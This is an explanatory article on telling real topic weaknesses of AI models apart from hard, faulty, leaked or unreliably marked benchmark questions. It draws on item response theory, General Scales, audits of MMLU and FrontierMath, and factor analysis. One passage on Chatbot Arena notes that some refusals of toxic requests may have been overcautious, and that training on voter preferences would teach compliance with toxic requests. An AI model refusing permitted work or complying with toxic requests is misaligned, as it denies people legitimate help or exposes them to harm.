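Reliably separating a topic with 70% accuracy from one with 60% takes about 350 items per topic. This figure comes from a power analysis, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends for judging whether a benchmark has enough items. With 100 items per topic, a benchmark can reliably separate only topics whose accuracies differ by almost 20 points or more.

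## Telling a weak topic from hard or faulty questions

Suppose a model scores 50% in geometry and 80% in law, on enough questions to rule out bad luck, while comparable models average 45% and 92%. The model is ahead of its peers in geometry and well behind them in law, so law looks like the subject to work on. Its raw accuracy is lower in geometry mainly because the geometry questions are harder for every model.

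### Absolute and relative weakness

An absolute weakness is a topic in which a model's accuracy is too low for what someone wants to use it for. A relative weakness is a topic where the model does worse than its overall level and the topic's difficulty predict. The residual measures relative weakness:

$$r_{m,t} = A_m(S_t) - \bar A_m - \bar A_t + \bar A$$

Here $A_m(S_t)$ is the model's accuracy on topic $t$, and $\bar A_m$ is its mean accuracy over all topics. The topic's mean, $\bar A_t$, is the average accuracy of the comparison models on that topic, and the grand mean, $\bar A$, is the average of those topic means. In this invented example, the model under test is R, and the comparison models are S and T.

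| | Geometry | Law | Biology | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model S | 50% | 96% | 85% | 77% |
| Model T | 40% | 88% | 73% | 67% |
| Mean of S and T | 45% | 92% | 79% | 72% |
| Model R | 50% | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| R's residual (points) | +7 | −10 | +3 | 0 |

In law, the residual is $80 - 70 - 92 + 72 = -10$. R trails the others by 12 points in law and by 2 points on average, so 10 points of the gap are specific to law.

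A model's residuals always add up to zero, so almost every model has at least one negative residual. If R beat S and T by 20 points in two subjects and by 5 points in the third, R's residual in the third would be −10 even though R leads there. Residuals are also noisier than plain scores, because the comparison models' scores have sampling error too.

Someone choosing between R, S and T for legal work needs to know how weak each model is in law relative to the others. A tutoring company that teaches geometry will care more that R gets half the geometry questions wrong, however the other models score. R's developer also has more room to improve the model in geometry (50 points) than in law (20 points).

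Subtracting percentages understates gaps near the top of the scale. R gets 20% of the law questions wrong while S and T average 8%, so R makes two and a half times as many errors. The same 12-point gap between accuracies of 50% and 38% means only 1.24 times as many errors. Statisticians often compare log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, for this reason. On that scale, the law gap is 1.06 and the gap between 50% and 38% is 0.49.

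### What to compare a model with

Other models are the easiest baseline to obtain, especially if someone has already published their item-by-item results. But comparing R with other models doesn't reveal weaknesses they all share. If R, S and T all scored 10% on questions about rotating objects in space, the residual would be close to what it is for a topic on which they all score well. The baseline also depends on which models are chosen. Replacing S and T with two models built for legal work would make R look worse in law, even though R hadn't changed.

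Human experts are a more independent baseline, but their scores are expensive to collect and depend on how one counts them. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* estimates the human score from a competition between teams of mathematicians. The score is about 30% averaged over the teams, and about 52% if a problem counts as solved when any team solved it. Both figures are adjusted for the competition's mix of difficulties. The same adjustment would put o4-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, at about 37%, but it scored 19% on the full benchmark, so the human figures may be too high as well.

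People and models also find different questions hard. In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested models on choosing the right repair after a monitoring system raises an alarm about a machine such as a boiler or chiller. Nine practitioners averaged 45.0% on a sample of 40 questions. Leading models correctly answered 10 of the 12 questions that none of the practitioners could. A baseline of human scores would count these questions as very difficult, which would make models look stronger on them than on other questions they find just as easy.

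A third option is to have someone rate the difficulty of the questions before any model answers them. Because these ratings don't depend on the models, they can reveal a topic in which every model is weak. They have to be accurate, though, and mean the same thing in every topic. The five difficulty levels in MATH would not work, since they rank problems only within a subject.

### Item response theory

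Topic means treat all the questions in a topic alike. Item response theory, which testing organisations have long used for exams, estimates a difficulty for each question and an ability for each test-taker from the same table of ones and zeros. In the two-parameter version, the chance that model $m$ answers item $i$ correctly is

$$P_{m,i} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_i(\theta_m - b_i)}}$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $b_i$ is the item's difficulty on the same scale, and $a_i$ is its discrimination, which is how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. With $a_i = 1$, a model of ability 1 has a 73% chance on an item of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. With $a_i = 2$, those chances become 88% and 12%.

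Software finds the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make the observed table most likely. The residual for a topic is then the model's accuracy minus the accuracy the formula predicts:

$$d_{m,t} = A_m(S_t) - \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} P_{m,i}$$

This version avoids the problem with gaps near 100%, and it can compare models that answered different items, provided the items overlap enough. It also helps find faulty questions. If weak models answer an item correctly more often than strong ones, its discrimination is negative, often because the answer key is wrong.

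But item response theory has the same main limitation as comparing models with each other. Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the scale has no fixed zero. If every model does badly on a topic, the software rates its items as difficult, even if the models share a weakness.

The estimates also change with the set of models and questions (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026, *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*). Models and benchmarks are replaced every few months, so the estimates quickly go out of date. Most versions also can't predict success on a new question, because its difficulty is unknown until models have answered it.

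### General Scales

Zhou and colleagues fix the difficulty scale before testing any model. Their method, General Scales, rates how strongly each question makes 18 kinds of demand. Eleven are general abilities, such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, verbal comprehension and modelling what other people believe. Five are areas of knowledge: natural sciences, applied sciences, formal sciences, social sciences and humanities, and everyday knowledge.

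The other two demands, atypicality and volume, make a question harder without requiring more ability. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in textbooks, tests or online. Volume reflects how long a fully competent person would need to read and complete the question. For example, a question might ask for ten simple additions and count as correct only if all ten are right. A model that gets each addition right 95% of the time would pass only about 60% of such questions.

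Each demand has a written rubric with levels from 0 (none) to 5 (very high) and three example questions per level. A puzzle that asks where Sally will look for her marble, which Anne has moved without her knowing, might be level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. The levels are meant to mean the same on every scale. As a rule of thumb, about one person in $10^{\ell-1}$ can answer a question at level $\ell$, which is one in ten at level 2 and one in a thousand at level 4. Zhou and colleagues leave calibrating these proportions to future work, so it is still a matter of judgement whether level 4 in logic is as hard as level 4 in law.

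GPT-4o rated the questions because rating thousands by hand would take too long. It produced almost 290,000 ratings for 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. As a check, five of the researchers rated 50 questions for each demand, three to a question, and discussed their larger disagreements until they reached a consensus. Agreement between the consensus and GPT-4o averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. That is good evidence that people and GPT-4o read the rubrics in the same way, but the human raters had also helped to develop the method.

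### From ratings to an ability profile

The ability profile has one number for each of the 18 demands. To calculate the number for natural science, for example, Zhou and colleagues take the questions at each level of natural science and drop those with a higher level on any other demand, because a question that needs level 3 science and level 5 logic is a poor test of science. They then plot the model's accuracy at each level and fit a falling S-shaped curve. The model's ability is essentially the level at which the curve crosses 50%, so a model with an ability of 4 gets about half of the level 4 questions right.

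In their 2025 preprint, Zhou and colleagues show why ability is more stable than accuracy. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, answered 62% of the selected natural science questions correctly and had an ability of 4.3. Copying the 699 hardest questions 500 times each would lower its accuracy to below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its accuracy at each difficulty level would not change. Similarly, if a benchmark's geometry questions are harder than its algebra questions, a model can have lower accuracy in geometry even if its ability is the same in both topics.

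Each model's profile is calculated from its own answers alone. If all models are weak on a demand, they all get low scores on it, so the method can show a weakness that comparisons between models hide.

Comparing a model's abilities with a benchmark's demands can also explain a low score. DeepSeek trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the outputs of its larger R1 model. The smaller model scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 59.1% on GPQA, and 61.8% and 13.3% on the easy and hard parts of OlymMATH, an olympiad math benchmark. All four tests are supposed to measure reasoning. GPQA requires less reasoning than the easy part of OlymMATH but much more knowledge of natural and applied sciences. Someone who took the GPQA score as a sign of weak reasoning might collect the wrong training data.

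A benchmark's label is often a poor guide to the abilities its questions require. Zhou and colleagues checked whether the questions in each of the 20 benchmarks varied widely in how much they required the abilities its creators said it measured, and required little of other abilities. None met both conditions. In MedCalcBench, a test of medical calculation, the questions varied widely only in how hard it was to find the relevant details in the text, so a low score could come from missing a number in a patient's notes.

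The high end of the scale is less reliable. The 20 benchmarks contain very few good questions at level 5 or above, and the curve fit gives half its weight to an artificial point at level 20 where accuracy is zero, so ability estimates near or above 5 are partly extrapolated. OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, answered 84% of the questions correctly, and testing current frontier models would need a much harder set. Zhou and colleagues say that the scales will have to extend upwards.

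### Predicting success on new questions

If the ratings capture what makes questions hard, they should help predict which new questions a model will get right. Zhou and colleagues tested this on 15 models. For each model, they trained a random forest, a prediction method that combines many decision trees, on the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard it is to guess the answer. They compared it with a random forest that used a numerical summary of the question's words, and with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned to predict success from the question's text.

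The table shows the AUC for telling successes from failures, with the calibration error in brackets. Always predicting the model's average accuracy would give an AUC of 0.5. The calibration error is the typical gap between the predicted chance of success and the actual rate. Both measures are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

| New questions from | Ratings | Summary of words | Fine-tuned Llama |
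|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks used in training | 0.839 (0.011) | 0.805 (0.032) | 0.840 (0.043) |
| New tasks | 0.810 (0.022) | 0.740 (0.047) | 0.788 (0.075) |
| New benchmarks | 0.747 (0.037) | 0.480 (0.114) | 0.692 (0.121) |

On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned Llama separated successes from failures as well as the ratings did, but its probabilities were less accurate. The ratings had a clearer lead on new benchmarks, where the summary of words did slightly worse than guessing. Once GPT-4o had rated the questions, training the predictor for one model took four seconds on a laptop processor, while fine-tuning Llama took 300 hours on a graphics processor.

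With an AUC of 0.747, many predictions are still wrong, and the AUC for o1 on new benchmarks was 0.710. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of questions that are hard for strong models.

The random forest uses the ratings directly, without the ability profile. The test therefore shows that the ratings contain information about difficulty, but it is only indirect evidence that a particular number in the profile is right.

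### Guessing

Multiple-choice questions reward guessing, and topics often differ in how many options they offer. If a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest with a chance $g$ of being right, its score $s$ and the share it knows are

$$s = k + (1-k)\,g, \qquad k = \frac{s - g}{1 - g}$$

By this formula, a model that scores 70% on a topic with true-or-false questions answers 40% of them correctly without guessing. If it scores 60% on another topic whose questions have four options, the figure is 47%, so the model is stronger on the second topic despite the lower score.

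The formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or picks at random, but models can often rule out some of the options, and additional options can mislead them. The best model in De Silva and colleagues' tests scored 73.6% on the original questions and 13.8 points less on a version with ten options. If all the original questions had four options and the model guessed at random when it didn't know the answer, it would know about 65% of the answers and should lose only about 5 points. The rest of the drop probably came from wrong options that looked plausible.

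General Scales gives each question a separate unguessability score, which is the chance that a random guess is wrong. A question with four options scores 75%. The predictor can then distinguish an easy question from one that is merely easy to guess.

### Wrong answer keys

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) reported errors in 57% of the MMLU virology questions checked. Fourteen experts checked 100 questions in each of the 57 subjects, looked for the original source where they could, and recorded any errors.

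Only 43 of the 100 virology questions were sound. Of the rest, 33 had a wrong answer key, 16 had unclear wording or options, 4 had no correct option and 4 had more than one. Many of the questions with a wrong key were simple, such as choosing the description of a pandemic, so the mistakes probably happened when someone copied the questions from a virology textbook.

The faults were spread very unevenly across subjects. Virology and college chemistry had 54 of the 107 wrong keys in the audit, 21 of them in college chemistry, while nine subjects, including philosophy and college physics, had no faults. Faults this concentrated barely affect the average for the whole benchmark, but they can put a subject at the bottom of a topic profile.

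If a share $w$ of the keys are wrong, a model that knows every answer scores $1 - w$, assuming that the remaining questions are sound. A model that knows a share $p$ of the answers will sometimes get a point by making the same mistake as the key. If its mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options, its expected score with $o$ options is

$$s = (1-w)\,p + w\,\frac{1-p}{o-1}$$

With four options, the scores for some of the error rates in the audit are:

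| Questions | Wrong keys | Highest possible score | Score of a model that knows 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of MMLU (estimate) | 1.4% | 98.6% | 88.8% |
| Abstract algebra | 6% | 94% | 84.8% |
| College chemistry | 21% | 79% | 71.8% |
| Virology | 33% | 67% | 61.4% |

Because of wrong answer keys, a model that is equally good at everything would seem 27 points worse at virology than at MMLU as a whole. The wrong keys also shrink the differences between models, so a true gap of 10 points in virology would show up as only 5.6 points.

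Gema and colleagues found that ten leading models of the time scored between 55% and 60% on all the virology questions, but between 86% and 93% on the sound ones. A developer who collected virology texts to raise the low score would have been training a model to fix a problem that was mostly in the test. In college chemistry, removing the faulty questions raised scores only from 53–65% to 64–76%, so the subject was still hard for these models, or they were still weak in it.

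Some other comparisons in the audit need more caution. Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th to joint first in virology, but on 43 questions each answer is worth 2.3 points, so the new order is mostly chance. In human sexuality, GPT-4's score drops from 91% to 43% when only the sound questions count. Removing a few faulty questions can't lower a score that much, so the two figures must come from different runs or contain an error.

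Comparing a model with other models cancels much of the effect of wrong answer keys, because they lower every model's score. The comparison is therefore useful for choosing between models, but it can't distinguish a topic with wrong keys from a topic that all models are weak in, so someone has to read the questions.

### Audits of harder benchmarks

Very difficult benchmarks may have more faults because few people can check the answers. FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, reported in 2025 that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Phan and colleagues later described a review in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers to the biology, chemistry and health questions. If all the disputed answers are wrong, a perfect model would score between 71%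 and 82% in these subjects.

Keeping only questions that leading models failed probably raised the share with wrong stored answers, because models nearly always fail such questions. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong stored answers, nearly all of those 2,100 questions would have passed this filter and made up about 16% of the 13,000 that went to human reviewers. The reviewers would have had to catch most of them.

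FrontierMath, whose problems come from expert mathematicians, had even more errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out in June. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350, which leaves 338.

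The changelog gives error counts by difficulty, not by branch of mathematics, so it doesn't show which topic scores were too low. But small categories can be badly affected even if errors are spread at random. An average category had about 13 problems, so the share of faulty ones would typically vary by about 14 percentage points from one category to another. Category scores on the old version are therefore a weak basis for deciding what a model needs to learn.

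The FrontierMath review also suggests that an easy way to look for faults is to have strong models check the questions first. A reviewer can start with the questions where several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key. A person still needs to check these questions, because models often share misconceptions and can agree on a wrong answer.

### Leaked questions

A model that saw a question and its answer during training can get the question right from memory. If these leaks are concentrated in some topics, the others look weak by comparison. Suppose a model would get 60% right in both law and chemistry without leaks, but it has memorised the answers to a quarter of the law questions. It would score 70% in law, and chemistry would seem ten points weaker.

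MMLU is particularly exposed to memorisation because its questions came from free websites. Gema and colleagues looked for it by comparing accuracy on sound and faulty questions, since a model that understands a subject should do worse on the faulty ones. In professional law and formal logic, models did about as well or better on the faulty questions, which the researchers take as possible evidence that the models had memorised the questions and their answer keys.

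The evidence is weaker than it looks because only 2 of the 18 faulty law questions and 1 of the 13 faulty logic questions had wrong answer keys. Most of the others had more than one correct option, so a model could choose the keyed one without having seen the key. A better test would use only questions with wrong keys and check whether a model gives the keyed answer more often than its other mistakes would predict. Virology would be a good topic for this test.

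General Scales addresses leaks with the atypicality rating, a judgement of how common a question seems. GPT-4o got 98.3% on a set of questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, and Zhou and colleagues connect such high scores to the low atypicality of the questions. But the rating can't show whether a particular model saw a question in training.

### When the marking is at fault

A topic can also look weak because of how answers are judged. Zeng and colleagues found such a case when they applied EvalTree to Chatbot Arena votes. They ranked 64 models within each group of requests and looked for groups where strong models ranked unexpectedly low.

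One such group was about inclusive and ethical communication in sensitive contexts. Two small open models, Zephyr 7B and Alpaca 13B, ranked well above GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, which were among the best models of their time. The group contained many toxic requests, which GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 tended to refuse, and voters tended to prefer the models that complied. Some of the refusals may have been overcautious, and voters would have been right to mark those down. But a developer who treated the low rank as a gap in communication skills, and trained on the answers that voters preferred, would have taught the model to comply with toxic requests.

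## Whether topic scores measure separate abilities

A topic score based on plenty of questions and a correct answer key can still give a developer no information beyond the overall score. People who design school and professional exams know this problem well, because candidates often ask for a separate score, or subscore, on each part of a test.

The objection rests on the fact that models that do better on one topic do better on nearly all the others. The simplest explanation is that one general ability drives all the scores. In that case, a model's geometry score, based on a few dozen questions, is a less precise measure of the same ability as its total score, which is based on thousands. The geometry score would add only noise to the total and would not be evidence of a distinct capability.

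There is solid evidence that models that score well on one task tend to score well on others. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, compared the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning puzzles. The average rank correlation between two tasks was 0.64, and the lowest was 0.11. It is less certain what this pattern implies about whether the tasks measure separate abilities.

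### Factor analysis

Factor analysis looks for a few hidden variables, called factors, that would explain the correlations among many scores. The version with one factor describes model $m$'s score on topic $t$, measured in standard deviations from the average model, as

$$z_{m,t} = \lambda_t\, g_m + u_{m,t}$$

Here $g_m$ is the model's general ability and $\lambda_t$ is the topic's loading, which is how strongly the score depends on that ability. Everything else that affects the score, including luck, goes into $u_{m,t}$. If these remainders are uncorrelated across topics, the correlation between two topics is the product of their loadings. With loadings of 0.9 for algebra and 0.8 for geometry, the correlation would be 0.72. If the actual correlation were 0.85, the two topics would share something besides general ability, and the analysis would need a second factor.

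A related method, principal component analysis, divides the total variance of the scores among uncorrelated components, from largest to smallest. Each component's amount of variance is its eigenvalue. With $T$ topics the eigenvalues add up to $T$, and if every pair of topics had the same correlation $r$, the largest would be

$$1 + (T-1)\,r$$

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, applied both methods to July 2026 data from a public leaderboard, covering 96 model configurations (a model with a particular reasoning setting) on twelve benchmarks. All pairs of benchmarks had positive correlations, with an average of 0.79. For that average, the formula predicts a first eigenvalue of $1 + 11 \times 0.79 = 9.69$, or 81% of the variance. The actual figures were 9.53 and 79.4%. The large first component therefore mostly reflects the high average correlation.

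To decide how many factors to keep, Zhu compared the eigenvalues with those of random numbers in a table of the same size. The first eigenvalue was far above the random value of 1.79, but the second was 0.91, below the random value of 1.57. This rule supports keeping one factor, usually called the general factor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found an even larger first component, which accounted for 90% of the variance in the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. The first component typically accounts for 40–60% in tests of people.

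### The subjects in Humanity's Last Exam

Benchmarks are broad, so the subjects within one benchmark provide a stricter test of the objection. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, examined the eight subject labels in Humanity's Last Exam. They gave models its 513 text-only multiple-choice questions, then kept the 29 models with nearly complete answers and the 428 questions that at least one of those models got right.

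In their main measure, Sharma and colleagues represented each question as a list of 29 ones and zeros, which record whether each model passed it. If chemistry questions tested a separate chemistry ability, the same models would tend to pass them, so their lists would be similar. Sharma and colleagues found the three largest components of variation among the lists, and the subject labels explained 3.5% of that variation.

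That number needs a baseline, because labels explain some variance by chance. The researchers simulated models with a single ability, for which the labels explained 3.1% of the variance on average and more than 4.2% only one time in twenty. They also simulated models with two or three abilities, each covering several subjects, to see how often their measures would detect the separate abilities. The last column gives the detection rate when the abilities have a correlation of 0.8.

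| Measure | Real models | Average with one ability | Detection rate at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance that subject labels explain | 3.5% | 3.1% | 79% |
| Extra similarity of questions within a subject (in standard deviations) | 0.016 | 0.006 | 55–72% |
| Median rank correlation between subject accuracies | 0.43 | 0.68 | 26–31% |
| Lowest correlation between a subject ability and overall ability | 0.81 | 0.82 | 17–21% |

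The two most sensitive measures showed no grouping by subject, so clearly separate abilities are unlikely. But if the abilities had a correlation of 0.9, the best measure would have detected the grouping only about a third of the time. Even at that correlation, a model's scores in two subjects could still differ by enough to matter. If models' scores in each subject have a standard deviation of 10 points, the gap between a model's two scores has a standard deviation of $10\sqrt{2(1-0.9)} \approx 4.5$ points.

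By the third measure, however, models' rankings changed between subjects more than a single ability predicts. Fewer than 1% of the one-ability simulations had a correlation as low as the observed 0.43. Sharma and colleagues take this as a sign of some subject-specific variation. The result is puzzling because a correlation that low is typical of abilities correlated at 0.5 to 0.6, which the first measure would almost always have detected. The simulation's assumptions may partly explain the discrepancy. It drew abilities from a normal curve, while most of the real models had similar abilities and a few were far from the rest. Luck affects the order of models more when they are nearly equal.

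The study covers about a fifth of the benchmark, and its measures can detect only abilities that match the subject labels. If solving equations were a separate ability that mathematics, physics and engineering questions all needed, the measures would probably miss it.

### BenchMIRT

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, extends item response theory to several abilities at once. Ai2 fitted it to the answers of 100 open models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without specifying what each benchmark was for. The analysis found two main abilities, general reasoning and safety. Scores on MMLU-Pro, GPQA and MATH, which cover very different subjects, all had correlations of at least 0.70 with general reasoning.

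BenchMIRT also predicted whether a model would answer a question correctly, without data on that model's attempt at the question. Its predictions were right 79% of the time, compared with 70% for a simpler method that assumes a model does as well on every question as on the benchmark overall.

Knowing how hard each question is can improve predictions even if there is only one ability, so the nine-point gain may not be evidence of several. Suppose a model gets 95% of the easy half of a benchmark right and 25% of the hard half, for an average of 60%. Predicting success on every question would be right 60% of the time, while predicting success on the easy questions and failure on the hard ones would be right 85% of the time. A fairer comparison would be with a one-ability statistical model that also estimates each question's difficulty.

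The plain benchmark average ranked models on new questions slightly better than BenchMIRT did. This result would be expected if the objection were correct, although it doesn't rule out small differences between topics.

Some benchmark labels were misleading. BBQ, a test of social stereotypes that evaluators usually count as a safety benchmark, had a correlation of 0.85 with general reasoning and almost none with safety. A developer who responded to a low BBQ score by collecting examples of fair treatment might be working on the wrong problem.

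### Haberman's test

Factor analysis shows whether topic scores rise and fall together, but a developer also needs to know whether a particular topic score is worth using. Shelby Haberman, a statistician at the US testing organisation ETS, proposed a direct test of this in 2008. *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores* (Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman, 2011) explains the test.

A test-taker's true subscore is the average they would get on that part over many equivalent versions of the test. Nobody can observe it, but there are two simple ways to estimate it, one from the observed subscore $s$ and the other from the observed total $x$:

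$$\hat s_{\text{sub}} = \bar s + r_s\,(s - \bar s), \qquad \hat s_{\text{total}} = \bar s + c\,(x - \bar x)$$

Here $\bar s$ and $\bar x$ are the averages over all test-takers. The subscore's reliability, $r_s$, is the share of its variance that comes from real differences rather than luck, and $c$ is a constant that depends on how closely the subscore and the total are related. If the first estimate is more accurate, the subscore has added value.

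The module's example is an imaginary candidate on an exam for primary school teachers. She gets 12 of the 30 mathematics questions right, where the average is 19.4, but her total score is close to average. The mathematics subscore has a reliability of 0.85, so the first method estimates her true mathematics score at $19.4 + 0.85 \times (12 - 19.4) = 13.1$. The estimate from her total score is 18.3.

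To choose between the two methods, Haberman calculates the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE). This is the share of the squared error that an estimate removes, compared with guessing the average for everyone. For the subscore, it equals the reliability. For the total, it is

$$\text{PRMSE}_{\text{total}} = \rho^2(s_t, x_t)\; r_x$$

where $\rho(s_t, x_t)$ is the correlation between the true subscore and the true total, and $r_x$ is the total's reliability. On the teachers' exam, the mathematics subscore wins by 0.85 to 0.76. In language arts, social studies and science the total wins, for example by 0.79 to 0.72 in science. The total is therefore a better guide to a candidate's science knowledge than the science score itself.

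The module also works through a reading test for ten- and eleven-year-olds, with 55 questions on word meaning and 18 on comprehension. For comprehension, the steps are:

1. The observed subscore has a variance of 4.20 and a reliability of 0.59, so the true subscore has a variance of $0.59 \times 4.20 = 2.48$.
2. Its covariance with the word-meaning subscore is 8.86. Luck doesn't affect this number, so the covariance with the true total is $2.48 + 8.86 = 11.34$.
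3. The total has a reliability of 0.87 and a true variance of 57.55, so $\rho^2 = 11.34^2 / (2.48 \times 57.55) = 0.90$.
4. The PRMSE of the total is $0.90 \times 0.87 = 0.78$, well above the subscore's 0.59.

The word-meaning subscore also fails, at 0.85 against 0.87, even though it has 55 questions. It makes up so much of the test that the total measures nearly the same thing.

A weighted average of the subscore and the total often does better than either one alone. For the imaginary candidate, the average is 14.4. On the teachers' exam, it had a higher PRMSE than the subscore or the total in all four subjects. This method is closely related to partial pooling, which pulls a small slice's score toward the model's average.

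### What real exams showed

Sinharay and colleagues summarise a survey of 25 exams in use, 16 of which had no subscore with added value. In *When Can Subscores Be Expected To Have Added Value*, Sinharay (2010) concluded from such data and from simulations that subscores have to meet strict standards to have added value. As a rough guide, a subscore needs about 20 questions, and its correlation with the other subscores, after correcting for measurement error, should be below about 0.85.

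An experiment by Sinharay and colleagues shows the danger of ignoring these standards. They split the teachers' exam into three short versions with ten mathematics and ten science questions each. Several thousand candidates scored 4 or less in science on the first version, the kind of result that would lead to extra lessons. On the third version, 49% of them scored above 4. The total score on the second version predicted the first version's science score better (a correlation of 0.50) than the second version's science score did (0.42).

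Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*, reduced the test to one line:

$$\text{value added ratio} = 1.15 + 0.51\,r_1 - 0.67\,r_2$$

A ratio above 1 means that the subscore is worth reporting. $r_1$ is the subscore's reliability, and $r_2$ is its correlation with the rest of the test after correcting for luck, which is the raw correlation divided by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. On an exam for doctors in training, one subscore had a reliability of 0.59, the rest of the test had a reliability of 0.93, and the raw correlation between them was 0.61. So $r_2 = 0.61/\sqrt{0.59 \times 0.93} = 0.82$, and the ratio is $1.15 + 0.30 - 0.55 = 0.90$, which means the subscore isn't worth reporting.

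Under the equation, a less reliable topic score must be more distinct to have added value. A score with a reliability of 0.9 has added value if $r_2$ is below about 0.91, while one with a reliability of 0.6 needs an $r_2$ below 0.68. Feinberg and Wainer report that the equation and Haberman's method agree on all 12 subscores of two exams. But with the rounded inputs they print, two borderline subscores are just above 1 by Haberman's method and just below 1 by the equation, so Haberman's full method is better for close cases.

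### Weaknesses that all models share

Factor analysis and Haberman's test use only the differences between test-takers, so, like comparisons between models, they can't detect a topic in which all test-takers are weak. If every model's geometry score fell by 30 points, every correlation, loading and eigenvalue would stay the same.

An analysis can miss such weaknesses. In the Humanity's Last Exam study, Sharma and colleagues removed 85 of the 513 questions because all 29 models got them wrong, and a question with the same result for every model can't correlate with anything. This step is normal in this kind of analysis, but it excludes the questions a developer would use to look for abilities that no current model has.

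A single factor also reflects how developers happened to train the models. If most developers train on similar mixtures of text and differ mainly in how much computing power they use, scores will rise together in every topic. Even then, a developer who added only geometry problems might raise geometry scores without raising the others.

### How the choice of models changes the answer

In a group of children aged six to sixteen, arithmetic and reading scores would be closely related because older children are better at both. The relationship would be weaker among children of the same age. Mixing small and large AI models, or old and new ones, similarly strengthens the relationship between their topic scores.

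An invented benchmark has 100 geometry questions and 900 others, and models score about 70% on it. Each model's true geometry accuracy is its general level plus a geometry-specific difference, which has a standard deviation of 4 points. The two columns differ only in how much the models' general levels vary. For simplicity, the score on the other 900 questions stands in for the total.

| | Mixed group of models | Close rivals |
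|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of general level | 15 points | 3 points |
| Standard deviation specific to geometry | 4 points | 4 points |
| Correlation of true geometry accuracy with general level | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| PRMSE of the geometry score | 0.920 | 0.543 |
| PRMSE of the other 900 questions | 0.924 | 0.286 |

In the mixed group, the geometry score narrowly fails the test. Among closely matched models, it is a much better guide to geometry than the average score, even though the geometry-specific differences between models are the same size in both groups. Most people who choose between models are comparing closely matched ones, so a general factor from a leaderboard with hundreds of models of all sizes is of little use to them.

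Real data shows some of this effect. Kearns's first factor accounted for 72% of the variance shared by the 19 tasks and was closely related to model size. After subtracting the scores that size predicts on each task, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Zhu's first factor was similarly related to release date, and adjusting for the date lowered its share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. With only 96 configurations, the uncertainty range for that drop includes zero. A strong general factor remained after both adjustments.

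Krakauer split models by release period and found that the first component explained 92% of the variance for models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% for those released from September 2024 onward, when developers began training models specifically to reason. Krakauer interprets this drop as growing specialisation. But the earlier group had eight models and the later one had four, and random scores for four models can easily give a first component as large as 64%.

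The abilities found also depend on the choice of benchmarks. BenchMIRT found two, safety and reasoning, in a collection of ten safety and six reasoning benchmarks, and Ai2 says that a different mix could produce different abilities. Without the safety benchmarks, it might have found only one.

### Studies that find several factors

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. The factors often did not match the tasks' formats or subjects. GPQA and TriviaQA are both question-answering tests, but GPQA belonged to a factor for graduate-level reasoning and TriviaQA to one for understanding long documents. Mathematics problems and story summarisation belonged to the same factor, which the researchers attribute to both requiring exactness.

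The count of eight factors depends on a lenient rule, which keeps factors with an eigenvalue above 1 until they explain 85% of the variance. Random numbers for 60 models and 44 tasks would produce more than a dozen eigenvalues above 1. Zhu's stricter comparison with random data would probably have kept fewer factors. The way the tasks group together suggests that any separate abilities may not correspond to subject labels.

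School tests give similar evidence. In TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science, countries' scores in the official content areas have correlations above 0.95, according to *IRT scoring procedures for TIMSS data*. Researchers also built subscores from patterns in the answers, for skills such as solving for unknowns and working with fractions and decimals, and these had correlations of only 0.15 to 0.63.

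Kearns also found three sizeable factors, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance, after rescaling the scores to allow for guessing and including model size in the analysis. Kearns argues that the single dominant factor was largely a stand-in for size. But rescaling the scores without including size gave nearly the same three factors, so they seem to result mostly from the rescaling.

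The best evidence that benchmark scores reflect more than a general ability comes from Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026). *AI Cartography* compared six structures on the answers of over 4,000 open models to six benchmarks. The researchers favoured a structure with a general ability plus a separate ability for each benchmark, which predicted held-out answers with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.90 for a general ability alone. However, some of the structures still fitted well when the researchers assigned questions to benchmarks at random, so the benchmark labels are only a partial guide to the abilities beyond the general one.

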